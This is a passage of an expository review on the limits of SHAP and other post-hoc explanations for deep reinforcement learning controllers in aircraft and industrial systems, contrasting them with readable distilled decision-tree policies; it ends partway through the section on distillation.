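# Limits of SHAP and other post-hoc explanations for deep reinforcement learning controllers in safety-critical systems

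## Neural controllers, Shapley values and SHAP

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network issues commands, each command receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase later rewards. Engineers have trained such networks to steer drones, run industrial compressors and, in simulation, fly a business jet. The trained network is a formula that turns measurements into commands, but nobody can read a control law from its weights. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method that scores, after training, how much each measurement contributed to a given command. Some engineers think these scores make the network's behavior understandable, while others doubt that they provide any of the evidence a safety case needs.

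### A network that moves an elevator

In *Online Adaptive Incremental Reinforcement Learning Flight Control for a CS-25 Class Aircraft*, Heyer, Kroezen and van Kampen (2020) trained two controllers to fly a simulated Cessna Citation, a business jet that Delft University of Technology operates as a research aircraft. One controls roll and yaw, and the other controls pitch. The pitch controller's network is small enough to describe almost completely.

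The pitch network has four inputs: the pitch rate (how fast the nose is rising or falling), the angle of attack (the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air), the pitch angle (how far the nose is above or below the horizon), and the difference between the pitch rate and a reference pitch rate. A conventional outer loop sets that reference to hold the altitude the pilot wants. The network's only output is the deflection of the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. The simulation runs at 50 hertz, so the network issues a new command every 20 milliseconds.

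The network has ten hidden neurons, with forty weights going in and ten coming out, excluding any constant terms. It is tiny by current standards, but reading the weights still does not reveal how it behaves. Each hidden neuron combines all four inputs and passes the result through a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends. The output neuron then combines the ten results and applies the same function. No single weight is "the pitch-rate gain", because the effect of one more degree per second depends on the values of the other three inputs.

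Heyer and colleagues ran 100 simulated flights starting from the speed and altitude used to train the controller (90 metres per second, 2 kilometres) and 100 more starting from 140 metres per second and 5 kilometres, a condition outside its training. The controller followed a profile of climbs, turns and descents in all 200 flights. A reviewer could watch every flight and still not know what the network would command for an unusual combination of inputs that did not occur in any of them.

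Passenger aircraft today mostly use gain scheduling rather than learned controllers. Engineers design many linear controllers in advance from a model of the aircraft, each for one operating point, and the flight computer switches among them as conditions change. At each operating point, the elevator command is a weighted sum of measurements such as pitch rate and angle of attack. The weights, called gains, set how many degrees the elevator moves for each degree per second of pitch rate or each degree of angle of attack. An engineer can look up these gains and compare them with those at the next operating point. According to Heyer and colleagues, such a controller cannot adapt to sudden changes in the aircraft, and designing it requires a good model. Their learned controller needs neither a prior model nor a table of gains. It uses a single function for all conditions, and the function's local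 slopes change with the state.

### How training shapes the policy

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the set of measurements at one moment, and the *action* is the command. The *policy* is the function that maps state to action, here the pitch network. After each action, the controller receives a *reward*, which here is minus the squared difference between the actual and reference pitch rates. The designers included no other term in the reward, so it does not account for structural load or elevator wear.

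The reward for a good action may come only later, so training uses the *value function*, which is the sum of future rewards that a policy will collect from a given state, with later rewards counting for less. Heyer and colleagues discount by a factor of 0.8 per step, so a reward ten steps later (a fifth of a second) counts for about a tenth as much as an immediate one.

Actor-critic training uses two networks. The *actor* is the policy, and the *critic* estimates the value function or, in this design, its slope, which is how much the value would change if each part of the state changed a little. At every time step, an estimator refits a local linear model of how the elevator moves the aircraft. The algorithm then corrects the critic so that its estimate for the last state agrees with the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the new state. To adjust the actor, it multiplies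 the critic's slope by the elevator's effect on the state and by each weight's effect on the elevator. It raises a weight if doing so would have increased the value, and lowers it otherwise.

Heyer and colleagues also kept a slowly updated copy of the critic to stabilise training. Of 500 training runs without this copy, 5.2 per cent broke down numerically, while none did with it. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (Hickling, Zenati and colleagues, 2022) describes another approach, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state and then picks the action with the highest estimate.

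The Citation controller keeps learning in flight, at a lower rate. An explanation of its policy therefore describes the weights at one moment and becomes outdated as they change.

### Explaining a policy after training

Engineers can make a controller understandable in two ways. They can train a controller in a form that a person can read, such as a short formula or a small decision tree; Hickling and colleagues call such explanations intrinsic. Or they can train whatever network performs best and explain it afterwards without changing it, which is called a *post-hoc explanation*. The post-hoc approach is attractive because it does not reduce performance. He, Nabil and Song (2020) chose it for that reason in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation*, to explain a quadrotor controller that turns a depth image and six flight measurements into velocity commands.

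A local explanation covers one action in one state, while a global explanation covers the whole policy. SHAP values are local, but engineers routinely combine them to describe a policy's behavior more broadly. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which treats the state as the input, the action as the output and the policy as the model, then computes SHAP values for every state in one or more episodes. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a study of an industrial compressed-air controller, does this at three levels of detail. Averages over many states rank the inputs, scatter plots show how an input's SHAP value varies with the input's own value, and breakdowns of single decisions help debug unusual cases.

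The simplest score would be the derivative of the command with respect to each input, but it can miss inputs that matter. He et al. give the standard example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, so the input gets no credit, although it is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0. The same problem occurs when an elevator command is near its limit. The S-shaped curve has flattened out, so every derivative is close to zero, even though something drove the command there. A useful score therefore has to compare the actual input with an alternative.

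### The Shapley value

SHAP borrows its comparison from game theory. Suppose that a company's profit depends on which employees come to work, and that $v(S)$ is the profit when the group $S$ turns up. How much of the profit is due to employee $i$? The answer depends on who else is there. The Shapley value averages over all the possibilities:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

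Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ employees, $S$ runs over every group that leaves out $i$, and the bracket is what $i$ adds by joining $S$. If the employees arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction in front of the bracket is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are already there when $i$ arrives. So $\phi_i$ is the average amount that $i$ adds on arrival.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state for games where an empty group earns nothing:

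- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares in each.

The proof starts with simple games in which a group $T$ earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside $T$ receive nothing under the null-player condition, and those inside must split the 1 equally under symmetry and efficiency. Every other game is a weighted sum of these simple games, so additivity determines its values too.

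### From a game to a network

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a method for explaining models. They replace the model, for one input, with a simple additive one:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i$$

Each $z_i$ is 1 if input $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. The constant $\phi_0$ is the base value, the model's average output when no input is known. When every input is present, the formula must return the model's output, a property called local accuracy. An absent input must also score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy all three requirements.

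Unlike a game that can be played with some players missing, a neural network needs all of its inputs every time. The pitch network, for example, cannot compute an elevator command without an angle of attack. The analyst must therefore supply a *coalition function*, the rule that gives the expected output when only some inputs are known. (Game theorists often call it a value function, but it is unrelated to the value function of reinforcement learning.) The usual method keeps the known inputs at their actual values, fills in the others with values from a sample of recorded states called the *background data*, runs the network, and averages the results. Marginal SHAP draws the replacements without regard to the known inputs, while conditional SHAP draws values that are likely given those inputs.

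Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not determine which coalition function to use. It singles out one way of dividing the credit after that function has been chosen. Every version of SHAP satisfies Shapley's conditions for its own coalition function, including versions that give different scores for the same network and state. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, warn against confusing conditions on the game with conditions on the model.

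The choice of background data matters just as much. In *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) explained a model's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man using two different backgrounds. Compared with the general population, his age and sex dominated the scores. Compared with other older men, the effect of sex vanished, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. An engineer explaining an elevator command on final approach must likewise choose between a background of whole flights and one of approaches only, which will produce different scores.

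### One command by hand

As a worked example, suppose a controller takes two inputs, the pitch rate $q$ and the angle of attack $a$, in arbitrary units, and outputs the command $2q + a$. The current state is $q = 3$, $a = 4$, and the background means are 0 for $q$ and 2 for $a$. Because the controller is linear, averaging its output over the background gives the same result as plugging in the means.

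| Known inputs | Expected command |
|---|---|
| None | 2·0 + 2 = 2 |
| Pitch rate | 2·3 + 2 = 8 |
| Angle of attack | 2·0 + 4 = 4 |
| Both | 2·3 + 4 = 10 |

The base value is 2. If the pitch rate is added first, it raises the command from 2 to 8, and the angle of attack then raises it from 8 to 10. In the opposite order, the angle of attack raises the command from 2 to 4, and the pitch rate then raises it from 4 to 10. The pitch rate adds 6 and the angle of attack adds 2 in both orders, so those are their SHAP values. Adding them to the base value gives the command, 2 + 6 + 2 = 10.

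For any linear controller, the marginal SHAP score of an input is its gain times its current value minus its background mean, that is, gain × (value − mean). An angle of attack of 4 with a gain of 1 scores 2 when the background mean is 2. If the background mean were 4, it would score zero, even though the controller had not changed.

With a nonlinear controller, the order of arrival matters. Sarpong and Commey use the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Against a reference of (0, 0), whichever input arrives first adds nothing and whichever arrives second adds 1, so each scores one half. Against a reference of (1, 0), $x_1$ has not changed, so it scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1, which is equally correct.

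### What KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP approximate

Each input is either in a coalition or out of it, so $n$ inputs make $2^n$ coalitions, and the exact formula uses all of them. The pitch network has four inputs and therefore 16 coalitions, which with 100 background states means at most 1,600 runs of a very small network. Twenty inputs make 1,048,576 coalitions, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond about that many inputs. A controller that works from a depth image has far more, since every pixel is an input, and the approximation methods are for controllers of that sort. A dispute over SHAP for the pitch network cannot be about approximation error, because its Shapley values can be calculated exactly.

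KernelSHAP treats the problem as regression. It picks a sample of coalitions, computes the expected command for each, and fits the additive formula $g$ to the results by weighted least squares. Lundberg and Lee found the weights that make this work:

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

For four inputs, each coalition of one or three gets a weight of 1/4, and each coalition of two gets 1/8. The empty and full coalitions get infinite weight, so the fit must match the base value and the actual command exactly. The regression returns the exact Shapley values if it is fitted to every coalition, but fitting it to a sample gives an estimate that varies from run to run. Chen and colleagues therefore ask anyone who reports such estimates to discuss whether the estimates have converged. KernelSHAP needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any controller that an engineer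 can run.

DeepSHAP runs faster because it uses the network's internal activity. It works backwards from the output, layer by layer, comparing each neuron's activity for the actual state with its activity for a background state. At a nonlinear activation function, such as a sigmoid or ReLU, it replaces the function with the straight line between those two points and uses the line's slope to pass credit back. It repeats this for each background state and averages the results. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024) lists dependence on the chosen background as a limitation and notes that larger samples make the scores more stable.

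The surveys disagree on how closely DeepSHAP approximates the true Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey describe it as exact for networks of linear layers and ReLUs (units that pass positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero) when there is a single background state, but Chen and colleagues class it as biased. An example with one neuron shows that it is not always exact. Let the output be $x_1 - x_2$ when that is positive and zero otherwise, with inputs 2 and 1 and a background of zeros. The output is then 1, and the exact Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, since the second input changes nothing if it is added first and lowers the output by 1 if it is added last. DeepSHAP's linear approximation gives 2 and −1. Both pairs add up to 1, so engineers would not detect the difference with the check they run most often, which is whether the scores sum to the output.

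### Where opinion divides

There is no serious dispute about this arithmetic, but people disagree about three questions when someone offers the scores as a reason to trust the controller.

A SHAP score may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match how the network actually computes its command. The coalition function feeds the network mixtures of real and substituted measurements, and some of those mixtures are states that no aircraft would produce. The score may also fail to describe flight behaviour, because it belongs to one command at one instant, whereas an aircraft oscillates or settles over hundreds of commands, each of which changes the state used to compute the next. Certification may not require the score either. An authority has to decide whether the aircraft is safe to fly, and it is not obvious that it needs a breakdown of individual elevator commands, even a perfectly accurate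 one.

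## The case for SHAP as an engineer's tool

The case for SHAP starts with an advantage it shares with every post-hoc method, that it leaves a working controller unchanged. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control*, Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering (2021) expect learned controllers to stay out of safety-relevant uses until people can understand their decisions. They propose SHAP because they think switching to a readable kind of policy means giving up the recent progress with neural networks.

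Liessner and colleagues applied SHAP to a network that drives a simulated car. The network takes seven inputs (the car's speed, its latest acceleration, the current speed limit, the next two limits and the distances to them) and returns one number, from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration. They ran the trained network on new routes, computed SHAP values at every time step, and coloured the plot of each input by its effect on the command. At one point the car accelerates fully and the current speed limit has the largest SHAP value, so they conclude that the car accelerates mainly because the limit is high. If an engineer expected this beforehand, the result gives them some confidence in the controller. Otherwise, they have a possible fault to investigate.

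Flight control suits this kind of check better than driving does, because flight dynamics gives definite expectations. Suppose the pitch network commands 4 degrees of nose-down elevator while the nose is rising too fast, and the base value is zero. The command is correct. If SHAP credits 3 of those degrees to the pitch rate and 1 to the angle of attack, the reasons look correct too, since a pitch controller should oppose unwanted rotation. But the same 4 degrees could consist of 6 degrees nose-down from the pitch angle and 2 degrees nose-up from the pitch rate. In that case, the controller's response to pitch rate adds to the rotation it should damp, and the controller may misbehave once the pitch angle term no longer offsets this error. A flight recording would show an ordinary correction in both cases. Faithful SHAP values would distinguish them, and because the values are in degrees of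 elevator, the engineer can compare them with a hand calculation.

### Four applications

*Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI* (Raz, Nolan and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy for an emergency in which an unpowered passenger vehicle, moving at 3 kilometres per second, must descend from 30 kilometres to 3 kilometres as fast as possible. *Explainable deep reinforcement learning for three-axis robust attitude control of flying wing* (Yue, Huo and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to control the pitch, roll and yaw of a tailless aircraft that uses drag rudders to yaw. *Enhancing Runway Configuration Assistant Model* (Ebensperger, Razzaghi and colleagues) explains a NASA tool that learned from historical records to recommend runways to air traffic controllers, and that does not control anything itself. The fourth application is the factory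 controller in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, which sets the output of up to three air compressors. Engineers at Delft, including de Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen, have also applied explanation methods to learned flight controllers in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

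| Study | Inputs and output | SHAP computation | Reported finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raz and colleagues | Time, altitude, velocity, flight-path angle; one of 11 angles of attack every second | KernelSHAP; 999 descents as reference data, one descent explained | Altitude matters most, then velocity |
| Yue and colleagues | Flight states, with added coupling and time-lagged states; three-axis control | KernelSHAP, plotted over time | The scores fit a flight-dynamics account of the control mechanism |
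| Ebensperger and colleagues | 32 inputs for hour, traffic, wind, cloud ceiling, visibility and flight conditions; a runway configuration | KernelSHAP; 300 cases explained | Wind matters most at three airports; the hour also matters at Denver |
| *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* | Tank pressure, demand forecasts, compressor levels; a setting for each compressor | 1,024 random background states; 120 states explained | Pressure matters most, usually followed by the nearest forecast |

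All four teams also showed that their systems work to some degree. The compressor policy, for example, used about 4 per cent less energy than the installed controller on a representative day. The explanations are separate from this performance. They rely on the scores adding up to the command and on their signs having a physical meaning, two properties that make SHAP attractive to engineers.

### Sums and signs

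Raz and colleagues publish SHAP values for six moments in one descent, chosen around jumps in the commanded angle of attack. The command goes from −8 degrees to −10, then to 0, then to 20. Altitude's SHAP value rises from 1.28 to 5.37 and velocity's falls from 3.67 to −0.02, but the four values add up to 5.58 every time. The SHAP values and a constant base value should add up to the output, so the output must have been constant too. The published values therefore cannot be a breakdown of the published commands. The software may have explained some other quantity, or the values may have been matched to the wrong commands. The finding that altitude dominates comes from the same analysis, so it is less secure than the plot suggests.

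In the runway study, Ebensperger and colleagues combined the 32 inputs into groups such as "wind" and "hours 0 to 6", and scored each group by the average of its members' SHAP values. But a group's contribution is the sum of those values. Averaging divides the total for six hourly inputs by six and the total for two wind components by two, and leaves the cloud ceiling unchanged. As a result, the group scores no longer add up to the recommendation, and their ranking depends partly on how many inputs each group has.

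In the compressor study, each SHAP value describes an input's effect on the sum of all the compressors' settings. An input that raises one compressor's setting by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3 therefore has a SHAP value of zero, even though it changes both settings. The study reports that the current compressor levels play only a secondary role, but leaves open whether they have little effect or the policy prioritizes pressure and demand. Their effects on different compressors may also cancel out, which separate SHAP values for each compressor would reveal.

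Checking the signs of SHAP scores can work as intended when the output is well defined. In the compressor study, low pressure and a higher demand forecast increase the total output, and high pressure reduces it, as any compressor engineer would want. However, the fixed-speed compressor's level tended to have a negative score when the machine was off, which looked wrong. The study suggests that demand may have been so low in those cases that even the machine's minimum output would have been too much, but advises caution about this reading. That is a sensible way to treat an odd score, although nobody tested the suggestion.

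SHAP values are hard to check when the output is not well defined, as with the runway assistant. A high cloud ceiling pushes the tool away from the configuration in question at Charlotte and towards it at Dallas/Fort Worth. This could be correct, since the airports have different runways, but Ebensperger and colleagues write that they cannot tell which configuration their Charlotte example refers to, so nobody can check its signs. The plotted wind value is also hard to interpret because it averages the eastward and northward components. A wind of 10 knots towards the east and 10 knots towards the south averages to zero, the same as calm air. That leaves the ranking, which has wind, ceiling and visibility at the top. The study is right that this is consistent with industry practice, but a poor runway policy could easily depend on the same three factors.

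Yue and colleagues draw the most ambitious conclusions from SHAP. They interpret the SHAP values over time using flight dynamics to explain how the networks control the aircraft and compensate for actuator delay, and why they are robust. Their simulations showed precise tracking in severe turbulence and with large errors in the aircraft model, which is evidence of robustness. However, they infer their explanation for that robustness from the SHAP values, and they mention no separate test of it in their abstract.

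### Checks against the controller

The clearest test of a SHAP explanation uses a policy whose rule the engineer already knows, because the explanation can be checked against that rule. Raz and colleagues, Ebensperger and colleagues, and the compressor team had no such policy, so they relied on weaker comparisons.

Raz and colleagues compared the SHAP ranking with robustness tests, in which they varied the starting conditions and counted how many of 50 simulated missions succeeded. The policy completed every mission only while the variation in starting altitude stayed within 5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the flight-path angle and 20 per cent for velocity. They take this as agreement with SHAP, which also ranks altitude first. But SHAP ranks velocity second and the flight-path angle last, the reverse of their order in the tests (although percentages mean little for an angle whose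 nominal value is zero). The comparison is also flawed because a vehicle that starts higher has further to descend, whichever inputs the policy relies on.

In another test, they left the vehicle where it was and falsified only the altitude reading that the policy received, as a faulty sensor would. False readings of less than twice the true altitude had no noticeable effect on the mission if they occurred only in the first 20 seconds. Errors lasting at least ten seconds, between 20 and 40 seconds into the descent, caused a failure. Raz and colleagues find the limited effect counterintuitive and attribute it to the test having altered only the policy's input and not the vehicle's motion. But SHAP values also concern the policy's input, so this test is the more relevant one, and it gives weaker support for altitude's ranking. It does not refute the ranking, because the false readings may have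 changed the early commands substantially and later commands may have compensated. Recording how much the commands changed would have settled the question.

Ebensperger and colleagues compared the runway assistant's SHAP results with permutation importance, which shuffles one input across the records and measures how much the tool's accuracy drops. They reason that if the two methods give similar results, the SHAP results are accurate. Both methods rank wind first at Charlotte and Dallas/Fort Worth, but at Denver SHAP ranks wind first and permutation importance ranks the hour of the day first. The tool also performs worst at Denver, with an accuracy of 53 per cent against 82 and 80 per cent at the other two airports, so an engineer would most need a reliable explanation there. Averaging the hourly scores may account for part of the disagreement. The methods also measure different things,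 since permutation importance measures the loss of accuracy and SHAP measures the change in the output, whether or not the output was correct.

The compressor team made the most thorough comparison. They averaged the policy's derivatives over 800 random states and got largely the same ranking as SHAP, with pressure first in every configuration. The main exception was a system of three compressors with three forecasts, where only SHAP ranked one compressor's level above the nearest forecast. The team also examined the policy directly by fixing the pressure at values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar, varying the forecast demand, and plotting the compressor settings it chose. At lower pressures, output rose with demand, which confirms the sign that SHAP gives to the forecast. Of all these comparisons, this test comes closest to an independent account of the policy, although it varies only one input and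 covers a few hand-picked pressures.

The same study then computed SHAP values for a policy after only five training iterations. Compressor level 1 ranked first, ahead of pressure. The study calls this ranking incorrect and concludes that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. But a barely trained network may depend on compressor level 1 more than on pressure, in which case SHAP was right and the policy was bad, which is what the check is meant to reveal. If engineers accept plausible rankings as evidence about the controller but dismiss implausible ones as noise, they can never use SHAP to find fault with a controller.

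### How people read the plots

The compressor team may not be unusual. Several researchers have measured how people use attribution plots, and the results give little reason to trust a reader's sense that a plot looks right.

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, asked 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, to decide whether cases were risky with the help of a model's score. In some cases participants saw only the score, and in others they also saw one of eight versions of Shapley values, shown as a bar chart of the four largest with short sentences describing them. Across 3,735 reviews, no version reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times those with no explanation, and none of the differences was statistically significant. However, the odds of reporting greater confidence were 1.58 times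 as high with conditional Shapley values, 1.55 times with a counterfactual version, and 1.49 times with a version that replaces missing inputs by their averages. A safety reviewer who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate is worse off, although the accuracy estimates here are imprecise enough to hide a modest benefit.

The participants also rated each explanation as clear or confusing. The version they found clearest draws each missing input independently of the others, so it is especially likely to feed the model combinations of values that never occur. The researchers could not predict these reactions from the usual automated measures of explanation quality, such as how quickly a model loses certainty when the top-ranked inputs are removed.

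Technically trained people can still miss a model's flaws when they have a tool for explaining it. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted several flaws in census data and gave 11 data scientists a model that predicts income from that data. Five participants used SHAP, and six used a generalized additive model, which lets a person inspect a separate curve for each input. For one flaw, the researchers set the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed. Three noticed that two inputs contained the same information about education, and one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three names. Having a plot did not make the flaws obvious, but these counts combine both tools and nobody worked without one, so they are not evidence that SHAP made anyone worse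 at the task.

Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 data scientists. Across the two studies, they found that participants trusted the tools too much and that few could accurately describe what the plots showed, even after a tutorial. Participants leaned towards deploying the model despite noticing suspicious things about it, even when the researchers showed them manipulated, nonsensical explanations. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to deploy it. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed 23 data scientists for *From Curiosity to Caution* and found a similar difference. Curiosity drove the novices, while the experts were efficient and cautious.

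Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained flawed image classifiers, using pictures in which a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background gave away one of the answers. They counted a model as flawed only if adding the giveaway to new pictures changed its answer more than 85 per cent of the time. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Some saw no explanation, and the others saw one of three kinds, including an attribution map based on the model's derivatives. None of the explanations helped participants who did not know what flaw to look for. The attribution maps did not help those who did know, either. The only method that helped them tests for a concept named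 in advance, and it helped only with visible flaws.

Those maps were not SHAP values, and how far the result extends is a matter of some dispute. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims in its subtitle that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for unknown flaws of this kind, and proposes a common measure for comparing methods. More importantly, none of the participants in these studies was examining a controller. A fraud analyst has no equation that determines whether a customer's age should raise or lower the model's output, whereas a flight-control engineer knows which way the elevator should move when the nose rises too fast. This knowledge could make engineers harder to mislead, but it could also lead them to stop checking at the first plot that agrees with the textbook.

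### SHAP as a source of hypotheses

A defender of SHAP can accept all this and still argue that it is useful as a debugging aid. Engineers can use it to decide where to look, then run other tests to find out whether anything is wrong. Checking a false lead takes an afternoon in the simulator, and a good lead may expose a fault that would not have appeared in hundreds of normal flights. Adebayo and colleagues provide some support for this view. When they compared attribution maps numerically with the known location of a planted signal, the maps did pick out visible signals such as the tag. They advise practitioners to decide first which signal they suspect, and then compute attributions on inputs that contain it.

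This claim is much easier to defend, but it requires tests that none of the four applications fully carried out. The hypothesis needs to be tested without SHAP. If SHAP suggests that altitude drives the descent policy, an engineer can take recorded states, change only the altitude reading, and see how far the commanded angle of attack moves. With four inputs and 11 possible commands, this takes little computation. The engineer also needs to write down the expected signs and rough sizes of the scores before seeing the plot. Otherwise, the engineer can find a physical justification for almost any score and may dismiss a surprising one, as happened with the ranking from the barely trained compressor policy.

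SHAP should also suggest something that simpler methods miss. The compressor team's sweeps of forecast demand showed sudden steps where the policy brings another compressor into use, which a ranking of inputs cannot show. For a pitch network with four inputs, an engineer can learn much of what SHAP would show by plotting the elevator command against each input in a range of flight conditions. SHAP is more useful when there are too many inputs to plot, such as the runway assistant's 32, but it is then harder to say in advance what each score should be.

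An unremarkable SHAP plot is harder to deal with than a suspicious one. A debugging aid can miss faults without doing harm as long as nobody treats a normal-looking result as evidence that the controller is sound. In practice, a team with a deadline will see sensible scores and move on, which means it is relying on SHAP to find faults. Researchers could measure whether SHAP can do this by adapting the method of Adebayo and colleagues. They could train a set of controllers, some with planted faults, such as a reversed pitch-rate response at high angles of attack or a dependence on a sensor that should not matter. They could then give some engineers SHAP plots and others only sweeps and flight recordings, and count the faults each group finds. They would also have to count false alarms, because Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps can point to a planted signal even in models that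 do not use it.

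## The case for controllers that can be read without SHAP

An engineer who uses SHAP has to check both the network and SHAP's explanation of it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that high-stakes uses call for a model that needs no separate explanation. She describes an interpretable model as having a constrained form, such as a short list of rules or a formula whose output always rises with a given input.

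### Rudin's argument

An explanation that matched a model everywhere would be equivalent to the model and could replace it. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and its user does not know which. Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time. Nobody can rely on it in a given case, because that case may be among the 10 per cent where it is wrong.

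An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model can reproduce the scores from race even if COMPAS never uses it. A copy of a pitch controller could likewise use the angle of attack where the network uses the pitch rate, and nobody would notice from the outputs as long as the two moved together.

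The argument needs some adjustment for SHAP, because SHAP values add up to the actual command in the state they explain and so lack the errors of a 90 per cent copy. They are still incomplete, since four scores for one state do not give the command in the next. Rudin suggests calling such outputs "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, which suits SHAP well. An engineer can use these summaries safely as long as nobody mistakes them for the control law.

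Rudin also claims that when the inputs are meaningful quantities, readable models are usually as accurate as other models, or nearly so. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. Her claim contradicts Liessner and colleagues, who defend SHAP on the grounds that using a readable policy would mean giving up the progress made with neural networks. A pitch controller's four inputs are meaningful quantities, but Rudin's examples are predictions about people, cables and loans, and a controller's mistakes also change the states it has to deal with next. Experiments with controllers are needed to test whether her claim holds for control.

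### Copying a network into a tree

Most of those experiments use decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the pitch rate is above 2 degrees per second, and each path through the tests ends in a command. Trees are hard to train by trial and error. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an existing method that scored 104 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs on cart-pole, a standard task in which a controller pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. They had more success training a network first and then copying it into a tree, which researchers call distillation.

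The obvious way to make a copy is to record the network's states and commands and fit a tree to them. This often fails in use. The tree makes a small error, the system drifts into a state that the network never visited, and the tree has no data for that state and makes a larger error. A method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) fixes this in a loop:

1. Run the current tree and record the states that it reaches.
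2. Run the network on those states to find out what it would have commanded.
3. Add these pairs to the data, fit a new tree, and repeat.

DAgger treats all mistakes as equally serious. Bastani and colleagues show how badly this can go by constructing a task in which one policy differs from the network in a single state and earns nothing, while another differs in almost every state and earns nearly the full reward. Their own method, VIPER, therefore gives each state a weight:

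$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

$V(s)$ is the network's estimate of the value of state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate if the controller takes action $a$ first and then follows its usual policy. The weight, $V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$, is the value lost by taking the worst action. Suppose that three elevator commands have values of −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2 in level flight, and −2, −2.5 and −12 close to a stall. The weights are 0.2 and 10, so VIPER samples the near-stall state 50 times as often when it fits the next tree.

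On the video game Pong, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as inputs, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes with a perfect score of 21. DAgger needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A VIPER tree of only 127 nodes scored 20. Even VIPER's trees may be larger than necessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that they do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

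### What a readable policy costs

The most recent results come mainly from small benchmark tasks. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a master's seminar project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a cart-pole controller, a network with two layers of 256 neurons. The tree checks at most seven conditions before each push of the cart, and it kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs, matching the network. While collecting training data, the researchers added noise to the network's commands so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls. They also gave the tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a constant times its rate of rotation. A textbook proportional-derivative controller uses the same quantity, so the tree is readable partly because its designers already knew a good control law.

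The network and the tree scored equally but behaved differently. The network made smooth corrections, while the tree switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, which would wear out an elevator's actuator. Under the tree, the pole rocked between two angles instead of standing still. Al-Tamari and Kadour give these angles as about ±0.5 radians, but a run fails at ±0.209 radians, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. They also say the results prove the motion will stay bounded, but 50 simulations cannot prove that.

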